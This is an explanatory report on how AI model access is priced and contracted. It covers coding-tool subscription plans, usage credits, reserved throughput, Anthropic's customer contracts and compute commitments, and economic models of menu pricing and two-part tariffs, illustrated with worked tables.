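| Arrangement | A light user pays | One of the five heaviest pays | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
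| Flat $20 | $20 | $20 | $326 |
| $20 including $20 of usage, extra at cost | $20 | $197 | $1,211 |
| No fee, tokens at list price | $5 | $197 | nothing |
| $20 fee, customers use their own API keys | $25 | $217 | $2,000 |
| Flat $20, half the conversations on Claude Haiku 5.5 | $20 | $20 | $1,136 |

**Credits and overage.** The heaviest users now pay almost ten times as much, and many would leave. The company would still make $1,211 without those five users, because it sells the extra usage at cost and earns no profit from them. The main drawback of this arrangement is surprise bills, as Cursor learned in 2025. Its old team seats allow extra usage by default and bill for it afterwards, while the new plans take it from a prepaid balance. According to KIberblick, automatic top-ups are off by default, so a customer who does nothing can't receive a surprise bill, though work on other companies'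 models stops when the balance runs out.

In April 2026 OpenAI offered businesses Codex seats with no monthly charge and metered use, but it closed them to new customers in June. A business can give everyone such a seat and pay nothing for people who never use it. Light users gain the most from these seats, which is a problem for the seller. If the 80 light users in the example moved from the flat plan to metered seats, they would pay $394 in total instead of $1,600, and the flat plan would lose the people whose fees cover the heavy users.

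**The customer's own key.** The customer uses their own API key and pays the model company directly, while the product maker charges only for its software. This removes the product maker's token bill, but each customer has to manage a second account with its own rate limits and spending caps. The product maker also loses any income that grows with use. Cursor addresses this with a surcharge of 25 cents per million tokens on many other companies' models. According to Cursor's *Team Pricing*, team customers pay the surcharge even when they use their own keys, and it funds infrastructure and Cursor's custom models.

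The surcharge is small compared with Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million tokens, but it also applies to tokens read from the cache, which cost only 20 cents per million. The 30-turn conversation uses 1.53 million tokens, nearly all of them cache reads, so the surcharge adds 38 cents to a 98-cent bill, or 39 per cent. On a model at half the price, it would add 78 per cent. Models whose cache reads cost less than 10 cents per million tokens are exempt.

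**Cheaper models.** Sending half the conversations to Haiku cuts the token bill from $1,674 to about $860, and no user pays more. But users who chose the tool because it offered Opus may notice, and a weaker model may take more turns or fail more often. Cursor shows users this choice as three settings. The cheapest, Cost, counts as use of Cursor's own models. The other two, Balance and Intelligence, can send a team's request to an outside model such as Claude, and the team then pays list price plus the surcharge for a model it may not have selected.

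**Charging per result.** The company could charge $2 for each bug the tool fixes and nothing when it fails. It would break even when

share of attempts that succeed = cost of an attempt / price of a result

At 98 cents an attempt and $2 a fix, the company breaks even if it fixes 49 per cent of the bugs. If it fixes three-quarters of them, each fix costs it $1.31 and leaves 69 cents. Heavy users then add to its profit, since each extra success brings in another $2. But if attempts lengthen to 60 turns, they cost $2.24 each, and the company would lose money even if every one succeeded. The customer knows what a fix costs, while the company bears the risk of long runs and failures. The company would also have a reason to refuse hard bugs, and the two sides would have to agree on what counts as fixed. Automated tests can settle that for some code, but it would be much harder to settle for advice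 or design work.

### When the supplier sells a rival product

Heavy users who face a $197 bill can buy from the model company instead. SemiAnalysis estimated in June that Claude's $200 plan allowed $8,000 of use a month. If that is still roughly true, the $20 plan, which has a tenth of the allowance, would cover about $800 of use, several times the $197 bill.

An independent company can't match that offer for long. At 15 cents per dollar of list-price use, the company-wide average calculated earlier, Anthropic would spend about $250 serving the 100 users and keep about $1,750 of the same $2,000 in fees, while the independent company keeps $326. The independent company pays Anthropic's list price, but Anthropic's own subscribers pay much less per token.

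Cursor lost customers this way. The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap* (2026) reported that Claude Code was taking more and more of them. Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* also describes competition from Claude Code and Codex as background to the sale. Even so, Cursor's revenue had roughly doubled in three months to about $4 billion, according to a June Forbes report cited by Amplifying. Revenue is a poor guide to profit when a company passes so much of it on to its suppliers, but it does show that many developers were willing to pay for an editor that offered models from several companies.

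Cursor responded by making its own models. Composer is built on open models from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor says that over 85 per cent of version 2.5 is its own work. The purchase by SpaceX, which closed on August 14, 2026, gave Cursor far more chips, and it told customers that this would let it offer better models at lower cost. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Cursor can now include its own models in a flat fee while paying only what they cost to run. The X Subscription does this, and charges extra for Claude by usage.

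A supplier can also stop selling. On August 28 OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed a cutoff of November 12. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because companies run by Elon Musk had broken contracts before. The statement did not mention competition, though SpaceX sells rival models. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of owner, so the sale to SpaceX, which secured Cursor's supply of chips, also put its access to OpenAI's models at risk.

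OpenAI let the deadline pass without cutting access, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, noted that even after a cutoff, users could have kept using the models with their own API keys at standard prices. They would have lost any OpenAI usage included in their plans.

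### Passing the risk to users

Until a product maker changes its plans, it bears the volume risk of heavy users and the bill risk of longer agent runs. Cursor bore both risks for its individual subscribers until June 2025, and GitHub bore them for most of its customers until June 2026. Existing contracts can slow the shift of these risks to customers. Copilot's annual subscribers kept premium requests until their year ran out, but GitHub raised the multipliers, so each request to the affected models used up more of the allowance. Cursor's team customers kept their old terms until renewal. Through refunds, Cursor also covered part of the bill for the first three weeks of the new pricing.

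Credits priced at API rates also pass the risk of price changes on to users. When Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on December 1, the number of input tokens that $20 of credit could buy fell from 10 million to 5 million. With credits, users pay for such an increase from the first day, and the product maker doesn't have to announce anything. If a plan instead includes a fixed number of requests, the product maker has to pay the difference or announce a change to the plan.

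## Spending commitments and reserved capacity

The company with the $20 coding tool paid list price for its tokens. A customer that spends millions of dollars a year can often pay less if it promises to keep spending. It can also reserve part of a provider's computing capacity, which it pays for whether or not it uses all of it. Either way, the buyer has to forecast its usage and loses money if the forecast is too high.

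### A minimum spend for a lower price

Model companies negotiate most of these contracts in private. Anthropic tells heavy users only that volume discounts may be available. OpenAI's enterprise customers commit to spending a set amount each year, and tokens bought at any processing speed count towards it. Because the commitment is in dollars, a customer who pays double for faster answers meets it with half as many tokens.

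According to Redress Compliance, a consultancy that helps companies negotiate with software suppliers, Google's Flexible Savings Plans give a 10 per cent discount for a one-year commitment and 20 per cent for three years. The customer commits to a monthly amount, can't cancel, and pays the normal price for anything above it. The plans cover Gemini, open models that Google hosts, and some other companies' models.

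The customer comes out ahead only if it uses enough of what it has paid for:

break-even share = 1 − discount

With 10 per cent off, the buyer has to use 90 per cent of the amount covered, and with 20 per cent off, 80 per cent. Suppose a company signs a plan that covers $100,000 of usage a month at list prices. This is what it would pay in different months:

| Usage at list price | Pay-per-token | One-year plan | Three-year plan |
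|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $80,000 |
| $80,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 | $80,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $80,000 |
| $150,000 | $150,000 | $140,000 | $130,000 |

Falling prices could make the three-year plan more expensive than paying by the token, even though the plan looks better in every row. The average price customers paid on OpenRouter fell by 17 per cent a year. If this company's prices fell at the same rate and its workload stayed the same size, its usage would cost less than $80,000 a month after about 14 months, and over the three years it would pay about $120,000 more than it would have by the token. Its workload would have to grow by about 20 per cent a year just to keep its spending level. Many companies' AI use has grown much faster than that, but a buyer who expects such growth can wait for it before committing.

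Redress Compliance recommends one commitment across the whole cloud platform, set no higher than recent spending. That is sensible because a company that also rents servers and storage can count those bills toward the minimum if its AI project fails.

### Buying through a cloud marketplace

A business that already buys from Amazon or Microsoft can pay for Claude on the same invoice, in the one-cent consumption units mentioned earlier. Every hour, Anthropic calculates the list price of the customer's tokens, subtracts any negotiated discount, converts the result into units and reports the number to the marketplace.

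The engineering assistant's 20,000 monthly conversations cost about $19,700 at list price, or 1.97 million units at one cent each. If the company had negotiated 10 per cent off, Anthropic would report 1.77 million units at the same unit price. The cloud bill therefore doesn't show whether a lower total comes from a discount or from lower usage. On Amazon, the customer can look up the breakdown in Anthropic's console.

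Unlike small developers, marketplace customers pay monthly in arrears and cannot use prepaid credit. A large customer that has negotiated its own terms receives them as a private offer, which Amazon's website displays for it to accept when it signs up.

Buying models through a cloud marketplace mainly saves paperwork. The customer's lawyers and accountants have already approved the cloud company as a supplier, and approving a new one can take a large organisation months.

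### Reserving capacity

A spending commitment lowers the price but does not by itself guarantee that the provider will have capacity for the customer's requests. To get that guarantee, the customer can buy reserved throughput, the right to process a certain number of tokens per minute.

OpenAI sells this in two forms. For models released before GPT-5.6 it offers Scale Tier, which gives access to one fixed version of a model. OpenAI's *API Platform* explains that customers sign an order form, can then add or remove units themselves, and must keep each unit for at least 30 days. On GPT-4.1, OpenAI charges $110 a day for an input unit and $36 a day for an output unit. By the token, GPT-4.1 costs $2 per million for input and $8 per million for output, so a unit that runs at full capacity day and night compares like this:

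| | Input unit | Output unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per minute | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| Tokens per day | 43.2 million | 3.6 million |
| Price per day | $110 | $36 |
| Same tokens at the standard price | $86.40 | $28.80 |
| Same tokens at double the standard price | $172.80 | $57.60 |

The share of the capacity that a buyer must use is

break-even share = price of the reservation / price of the same capacity bought by the token

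Even at full use, Scale Tier on GPT-4.1 costs 127 per cent of the standard pay-per-token price for input and 125 per cent for output. It makes more sense as an alternative to paying extra for speed. If fast processing cost double the standard price, as it does on GPT-6.2 Astra, Scale Tier units would break even at about 63 per cent use. But customers can buy fast processing one request at a time without reserving capacity, so few businesses that are busy only in office hours would save money with Scale Tier. They would buy it because they need to avoid having requests slowed or refused.

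For GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI sells reserved capacity in dollars per minute. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* promises capacity on top of the usual rate limits, even at peak times. The customer has to choose a model but can divide the reserved amount between standard and priority processing, short and long prompts, and different regions, though not use it for batch work.

Suppose a company reserves $5 of capacity a minute, or $7,200 a day. It uses the full amount for ten hours and $1 a minute for the other 14. Its usage comes to $3,840, or 53 per cent of its reservation. If the reservation carries no discount, the company has paid $1.88 for every dollar of tokens it used.

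Google sells similar capacity in "generative scale units". *GCP Provisioned Throughput*, a guide from the cloud cost software company nOps, lists terms of a week, a month, three months or a year. Google charges the same for a unit however much of it the customer uses.

Google averages the usage of customers with reserved capacity over a short window, so they can send bursts above their per-second rate. Google Cloud's *Use Provisioned Throughput* gives the example of one unit of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which processes 2,690 tokens a second. If Google measures usage over 120 seconds, the customer can send up to 322,800 tokens in that time, many of them at once. The window is shorter for customers with more units. Google normally processes traffic above the limit at pay-as-you-go prices, according to *Quantitatively Right-Sizing Gemini Provisioned Throughput for Your Workloads*, a guide on its developer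 forum.

Microsoft offers discounts on monthly and yearly reservations of capacity for OpenAI's models on Azure. An output token uses more of that capacity than an input token. For GPT-4.1 and later models, the ratio between the two generally follows the ratio of their prices. On GPT-4.1, an output token counts as four input tokens, so a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens uses as much capacity as 4,000 input tokens. Charges for a deployment continue until the customer deletes it, even if it is no longer needed.

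### How much to reserve

A customer doesn't need to reserve enough capacity for its busiest hour, because it can pay for overflow traffic by the token. Suppose, at invented prices, that a reserved unit costs $60 a day and can process $100 of tokens if it runs all day. Reserving a unit then saves money only if it is busy more than 60 per cent of the time. If the customer's traffic fills ten units for eight hours, six for another eight and two overnight, it spends least by reserving six. Each of those six is busy for at least two-thirds of the day, while the other four would be busy for only a third.

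| Units reserved | Reservation per day | Overflow bought by the token | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| 2 | $120 | $400 | $520 |
| 6 | $360 | $133 | $493 |
| 10 | $600 | $0 | $600 |

Reserving six units is the best choice, because the sixth is busy for 16 hours a day (67 per cent of the time) and the seventh for only eight (33 per cent). A customer who looked only at the average would see that the ten units were 60 per cent busy, conclude that reserving all ten was no worse than paying by the token, and miss a saving of $107 a day.

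A reservation also ties the customer to a model. A frontier model version's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks, so a customer who reserves capacity for a year may spend most of that year running a model that many others have left. OpenAI limits that risk by letting customers reserve for as little as 30 days, and Microsoft lets them exchange reservations when their needs change.

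### Anthropic's customers

Commitments matter even more to the provider, because many of Anthropic's business customers can leave at short notice. Usage fees brought the company $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That was 79 per cent of revenue, about the same share as in the first half.

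Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small number of customers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm for investors, reports that about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September and together supplied 74 per cent of revenue. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. About 250 customers spent more than $10 million each. The five largest supplied a quarter of revenue over nine months, or about $8.3 billion, so losing one of them could cost Anthropic more than a billion dollars a year.

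An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Customers who are happy with the model keep paying, but they can stop. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies scrutinising their Claude bills. It cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 per cent of which put their cost savings from AI below 10 per cent. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

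Anthropic has responded by steering business customers towards multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, with a fixed minimum spend and cheaper tokens. Its accounts show its progress in a figure called "remaining performance obligations". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains this as deferred revenue plus amounts under non-cancellable contracts that the company has yet to record as revenue. Deferred revenue is money customers have paid for services they haven't yet received.

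| | End of June 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted future revenue | $10.8 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Revenue in the quarter just ended | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Contracted revenue as a share of that quarter's | 93% | 81% |

Anthropic's contracted revenue grew by 28 per cent in three months, but its total revenue grew by 47 per cent, so it became slightly more dependent on customers without spending commitments. Its $13.8 billion in unfulfilled contracts equals only about two and a half months of sales. Anthropic expects to record about 75 per cent of that amount within a year, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic未履行合同金额138亿美元，预计未来12个月确认75%* (2026), a Chinese news brief.

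Contract discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune). Without them, revenue would have risen by $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion.

### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic buys most of its computing by committing to purchases in advance. According to Herrera and Kahn, its October filing disclosed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Chip leases raised the total to as much as $750 billion.

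Anthropic amended the filing a week later, on November 2, and raised the figure to $895.4 billion, including leases that have not begun and agreements signed after September. The minimum for Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two versions, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

| Part of the $895.4 billion | Amount |
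|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030, including the line above | $447.5 billion |
| Due later, nearly all by 2045 | about $448 billion |
| Under agreements that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that depend on conditions | $213.8 billion |

The last line overlaps with the others. The total also leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts with no fixed amount. Some of the long contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the minimum owed to Amazon at $110 billion.

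Anthropic has about 15 cents of revenue under contract for each dollar due to suppliers in the next year. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue over the year would be about $68 billion, close to the $69.8 billion due. If customers used no more than they did that quarter and token prices fell by a fifth, revenue would drop to about $57 billion, leaving a gap of $13 billion before salaries.

Anthropic says in its list of risks that it has to add customers and revenue quickly to meet its commitments. It warns investors that "we expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time" and that its spending on computing may not lead to more revenue.

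### Where the risk ends up

Suppose Anthropic rents chips to serve a developer who expects to use $1 million of tokens a month. If the product fails, a developer who pays per token can stop sending requests, leaving Anthropic with idle chips. Anthropic has to keep paying for them if it signed a take-or-pay agreement, but a flexible contract lets it return them, and the cloud company then has to find another customer.

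Anthropic has both kinds of commitment. Its deal with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to the capefearadvisors investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. If Anthropic cancelled, it would owe about $3.75 billion for the notice period. SpaceX, which sells rival models, can also take the chips away with 90 days' notice.

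If the same developer had committed to spend at least $900,000 a month and had ten months left, it would owe Anthropic $9 million for tokens it no longer wanted. Anthropic could sell the unused capacity to another customer and so be paid twice for it. The developer would have taken back the risk that its usage would fall in exchange for a 10 per cent discount.

A take-or-pay contract still leaves the cloud supplier at risk, because the customer may be unable to pay. Some suppliers also need outside finance to buy chips and build data centres, as Radar Digital notes, so their lenders also depend on developers continuing to send prompts. If suppliers can't raise that money, Anthropic may get its capacity late or not at all, and its customers would get slower answers and tighter usage limits.

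Anthropic also pays more for flexibility when it buys computing. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $2 billion of accounting charges for a programme that matches donations and to $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing bought under multi-year contracts. If the short-term computing had cost 11 per cent less, Anthropic would have had almost no loss.

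### Is the mismatch as alarming as it looks?

The most common reply is that demand is growing fast enough to cover the payments. After the next 12 months, the commitments up to 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Annualised third-quarter revenue would have to rise by about 70 per cent to match that, which would take less than a year and a half at 10 per cent growth a quarter. Revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter, but that was down from 144 per cent in the second, and part of the slowdown was specific to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, attributed it to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Anthropic could lose customers even while the market as a whole was growing quickly.

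Anthropic also has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz pointed out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, that its cash flow in the first half was positive, and that it would need more computing, not less. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It then raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The September and November sums together would cover about half of the payments due by 2030, even if Anthropic's revenue only covered its other costs. That makes a crisis in the next year or two unlikely, but it does little to cover the payments that run to 2045.

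The third reply is that computing can go to research when customers don't want it. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half, while EconoTimes puts Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.9 billion. On these figures, nearly three-quarters of the computing already went to other uses. (The total is lower than the $12.1 billion used earlier for serving and research together, probably because Herrera and Kahn's research figure includes other costs. Computing would then have taken about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue, not 74.) Idle chips could train the next model, which might win the customers back if it is better.

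If customer demand fell, Anthropic could move the spare chips to research, so little capacity would go to waste. Those chips would immediately stop earning money, but the bill from Amazon or Google would stay the same. Anthropic could handle a short dip in demand this way quite well, but after a long one it would have to cut the research too.

Short-term contracts are probably the better protection. They accounted for about half of Anthropic's computing expense in the third quarter, and it could let them run out within months if customers left. Anthropic plans to replace them with long-term capacity, much of it in data centres dedicated to its own use, which will lower the cost of each chip but leave the company with fewer chips that it can give up.

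## Which contract suits which buyer: economic theory and a worked comparison

Anthropic can't tell in advance which customers will use a lot of tokens, and many customers can't tell either. Economists treat these as two separate problems. If customers know their own needs, the provider can offer several plans and let each customer choose the one that fits, but if they don't, the contract also has to settle who pays when a forecast is wrong.

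### Many tasks, one number

A lawyer may have one difficult task that is worth a lot, while a student has dozens of small ones, and the provider can't see what either of them would pay. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, showed that under certain assumptions one number captures everything about a customer that matters for pricing. They assume that more tokens make an answer more valuable, but by less and less:

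value of a task = *w* × *x*^σ

Here *x* is the number of tokens spent on the task, *w* is how much the customer cares about it, and σ is a number between 0 and 1. If σ is one half, a customer needs four times as many tokens to double the value. A customer with a fixed budget of tokens divides it among their tasks to get the most out of it, and the total value is then θ × budget^σ, where

θ = (sum of *w*^(1/(1−σ)) over all tasks)^(1−σ)

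The number θ measures the customer's overall demand. These three invented customers each have 100 tokens to spend, and σ is one half:

| Customer | Weights of their tasks | θ | Best use of 100 tokens | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | one task of 5 | 5 | all on one task | 50 |
| Programmer | one of 3, one of 4 | 5 | 36 and 64 | 18 + 32 = 50 |
| Student | 25 tasks of 1 | 5 | 4 on each | 25 × 2 = 50 |

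They would all pay the same for any given budget, so the provider doesn't have to tell them apart. *The Economics of Large Language Models*, a conference presentation of the same work, extends the result to any mix of input and output tokens, and to fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to a customer's own data.

### A menu for light and heavy users

The provider still doesn't know each customer's θ. Suppose serving a million tokens costs it $1, two-thirds of customers are light users with a θ of 6, and the rest are heavy users with a θ of 10. With σ at one half, *X* million tokens a month are worth θ × √*X* dollars to a customer. If tokens sold at cost, a light user would buy 9 million a month and a heavy user 25 million.

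The provider would like to charge each of them the full value, which is $18 for the small plan and $50 for the large one. But the heavy user would get $30 of value from the small plan and keep $12, so the large plan can't cost more than $38. The provider earns more by shrinking the small plan until it tempts the heavy user less:

| | Light user's plan | Heavy user's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 million | 25 million |
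| Monthly price | $12 | $42 |
| Price per million | $3.00 | $1.68 |
| Cost of serving | $4 | $25 |
| What the user gains | nothing | $8 |

The provider now makes $33 from every three customers instead of $31. The heavy user pays more in total but less per token, and gets as many tokens as they would have bought at cost. The light user gets less than half as many, only because a more generous small plan would attract the heavy user.

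With many kinds of customer, the rule for the size of each plan is

θ − (1 − *F*(θ)) / *f*(θ) = marginal cost

where *F*(θ) is the share of customers with a lower θ, *f*(θ) measures how many customers are close to it, and marginal cost is the cost of adding a little more value to the plan. The subtraction allows for the discount the provider has to give all heavier users when it improves a plan. With two groups, it is the number of heavy users per light user times the gap between them, here ½ × 4 = 2, so the provider designs the small plan as if the light user's θ were 4.

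An article from the Toulouse School of Economics, where Smolin works, describes three ways the provider can sell the same two plans. Under a maximum-spend plan, the customer buys credits, such as $12 for 4 million tokens. Under a minimum-spend plan, the heavy user commits to spending at least $42 and pays $1.68 per million tokens. Under a two-part tariff, the heavy user pays a fixed fee of $17 plus $1 per million tokens.

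A two-part tariff for the light user could be $6 plus $1.50 per million tokens, but it needs a token cap. Without one, the heavy user would buy 11 million tokens on it and be $2.67 better off than on the large plan.

### What the result depends on

Bergemann and colleagues' main result is that a single seller cannot earn more from any other way of charging than from a menu of token budgets. They assume that customers know their own tasks and all have the same σ, that the left-hand side of the rule above rises with θ, and that a customer's θ reveals nothing about which tasks they value most. The last condition would fail if, for example, most heavy users were programmers, and the provider might then earn more by setting separate limits or prices for coding.

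In this theory, the provider makes its money on the size of the budget and deducts each kind of token from it in proportion to what the token costs to produce. If an output token cost three times as much to produce as an input token, it would use up three times as much of the budget. Overcharging for output would only push customers into a worse mix of tokens. Anthropic's hidden credit rates may well follow its costs more closely than its list prices do, but outsiders would need to know those costs to check.

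Describing each customer by a single number makes the problem much simpler. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026) studies sellers with several goods whose customers differ in how they value each one. In its model, the best menu of two-part tariffs for a typical mix of customers has infinitely many entries, and typically no menu of uncapped two-part tariffs is the best the seller can do. Real price lists have a handful of plans, so either a provider's customers fit the one-number model fairly well or the provider gives up some profit to keep its list short.

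Buyers also differ in how impatient they are, and *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) analyses this alongside differences in value per task and number of tasks. In its basic case, buyers gain nothing by misstating their impatience, because each buyer prefers the service level that the seller would choose for them. That fits current rate cards, which let customers choose between batch, standard and fast services.

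### When a cheaper model is available

The two-plan example has a single seller, but in practice customers can also use open models. Bergemann and colleagues add rivals that sell a weaker model at cost, and customers then fall into three groups. Those with a low θ use only the weaker model. Those with a high θ get the same budget from the leading provider as they would without the rivals. For customers in between, the leader offers a budget just large enough that they don't also buy tokens elsewhere. Smolin therefore advises companies facing open models to lower prices for the middle of the market.

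OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna deeply and left the top version's price unchanged, which is roughly what the theory predicts. DeepSeek's R1 should have been the clearest case, but rivals' prices hardly moved after its release, perhaps because many customers don't regard an open model as a substitute.

### Do linear API prices put growth before profit?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish linear prices for developers, so the millionth token costs as much as the first. A seller that only wanted profit would use a menu, so Smolin reads the linear price as a sign that providers are putting adoption and growth first. As support, the Toulouse article notes that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by around 90 per cent in 16 months.

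A linear price gives the greatest total benefit only if it equals the marginal cost. In the example with two light users and one heavy one, the results are:

| How the provider charges | Its profit | Users' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per million tokens, equal to cost | $0 | $43.00 | $43.00 |
| $2 per million, the most profitable single price | $10.75 | $21.50 | $32.25 |
| The menu of two plans | $33.00 | $8.00 | $41.00 |

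Actual API prices are closer to the second row than the first. Serving cost Anthropic 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also told a business partner that its gross margin on existing models was around 75 per cent, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post summarising reporting by The Information. Mowshowitz calculated that its cash flow for the half-year was $3.9 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has put off profit. One defence of Smolin's reading is that chips have been scarce. If one customer's token displaces another's, its true cost is what the other customer would have paid, so a price far above the cost of electricity can still be efficient.

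Large customers don't pay the linear price. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that both companies give discounts to customers that commit to spending. Parekh reports that managers at software firms put the discount at around 15 per cent, and that more than 1,000 firms spent over $1 million each with Anthropic in the year to June. The published rate is better seen as one of several contracts on offer, for customers who have not committed to any spending.

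The companies differ in what happens when a customer uses up its commitment. Anthropic ends the discount, OpenAI allows the rest of the month and one more to negotiate, and the large cloud companies typically keep the discount going. If a company commits $10 million at 15 per cent off, the commitment covers $11.8 million of usage at list price. If it then uses $15 million at list price, it would pay $12.75 million with the discount continued, but about $13.2 million under Anthropic's rule, because the price of usage beyond the commitment rises by 18 per cent when the discount ends. One buyer said, "The second you hit the cap, you get phone calls and emails". A menu of contracts needs a barrier of this kind, or customers would have little reason to reveal how much they expect to use.

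By November, Anthropic was offering discounts above 30 per cent and credits of up to $2,000 per user, according to *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets* (Faisal, 2026). The credits were meant to promote its newer products, and the steepest discounts went to customers who could prove they spent a set share of their AI budget with Anthropic.

Suppose a company has $10 million of AI work at list prices and gives Anthropic 60 per cent of it at 15 per cent off, for $5.1 million (the shares are invented). If it gave Anthropic 80 per cent and got 30 per cent off all of that work, it would pay $5.6 million, so the extra $2 million of work would cost $500,000. A rival would have to offer 75 per cent off to keep that work.

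Competition could also explain linear prices, independently of growth. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. An app that spends $200 a month with each of three providers wouldn't pay each of them a $500 fixed fee. If providers published volume discounts, resellers could also pool small customers' orders and collect the discount themselves.

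Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024 and interprets it as the point when competition replaced technology as the main cause of price cuts. The test can estimate when the trend changed, but it can't establish why.

A clearer sign of competition is that OpenAI halved the price of new models for customers who reach them through intermediaries such as OpenRouter and Vercel, since those customers can switch most easily. OpenRouter said that more of its customers then chose OpenAI's models. Still, competition has not pushed the prices of closed models down to cost. Fradkin concludes that models differ enough for providers to keep some pricing power, and providers' margins support that conclusion. Competition seems to explain why the rate card is linear better than the growth motive does, while the private contracts look much like the menus in the theory.

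### When buyers don't know their own demand

Unlike customers in the menu model, a developer launching a product doesn't yet know what it will need, and a provider can profit by signing a contract with the developer before it finds out.

Suppose a month of AI work will be worth either $400 or $1,000 to a company, with equal odds, and serving it costs the provider $50. If the provider sets one price after the company learns the value, it can charge $1,000 and sell half the time, for an average profit of $475, or charge $400 and always sell, for a profit of $350. If it offers a contract beforehand, the company will pay up to $650 for the right to buy the service at $50, because that right is worth $650 on average. The provider then earns $650, and the company gets the service whether the work is worth $400 or $1,000. The company pays $700 in total, so it loses $300 in a bad month and gains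 $300 in a good one.

Upfront payment suits the provider because the buyer hasn't yet learned anything it could use to negotiate a lower price. It also removes the provider's reason to set prices so high that buyers give up some useful work.

Bergemann and Wang worked out the best contract when customers have forecasts of differing optimism. In their main example, a customer's demand is a forecast between 1 and 2, multiplied by a luck factor between a half and 1. Scaled so that a million tokens cost $1 to serve, their formulas give these two-part tariffs:

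| Forecast | Upfront fee | Price per million tokens | Average use | Average total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $175 | $2.50 | 87.5 million | $394 |
| 1.5 | $350 | $1.50 | 350 million | $875 |
| 2 | $700 | $1.00 | 1,400 million | $2,100 |

The most optimistic customer pays the largest fee but only $1.50 per million overall, while the most cautious of the three pays $4.50.

The fee discourages exaggerated forecasts because it hurts customers whose demand falls short. If a customer forecasts 2 but its demand is 1, the worst case, it loses $100 on the contract. A customer who forecasts 1.25 gains $65 at the same demand. If demand is 1.25 for both, the customer who forecast 2 gains $238 and the other gains $200.

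The provider can replace the fee with a minimum spend and earn the same, as long as the timing of payments doesn't matter to the buyer. Timing does matter to a start-up that is short of cash. Suppose that, for the company in the earlier example, paying $1 today is as costly as paying $1.20 later. A $650 fee today is then equivalent to $780 later, and the provider would have to cut the fee to about $540. A $700 minimum avoids that extra cost because it is due at the end of the month, whether or not the company uses the service. Minimum spend is then the better contract for both sides, as long as the provider can trust the company to pay.

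A developer can always buy at the published rate without committing, which works much like buying on a spot market. Bergemann and Wang found that a spot market run by competitors forces the provider to give customers with high forecasts a flat discount on top of their contract terms, while those with low forecasts may get nothing better than the spot price. They expect a seller who also runs the spot market would often make it worse on purpose to push customers into contracts. Tight rate limits for uncommitted customers would have that effect, though a shortage of chips would explain them equally well.

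Some developers don't know whether a model can do the task they need. Du, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Pricing of LLM Services under Two-Sided Learning*, model a user who learns from each success or failure and a provider who sees only whether the user keeps buying. Suppose a solved task is worth $1 and the user starts out considering every success rate equally likely. The user would then pay up to 75 cents for the next call after eight successes in ten tries, and up to 25 cents after two in ten.

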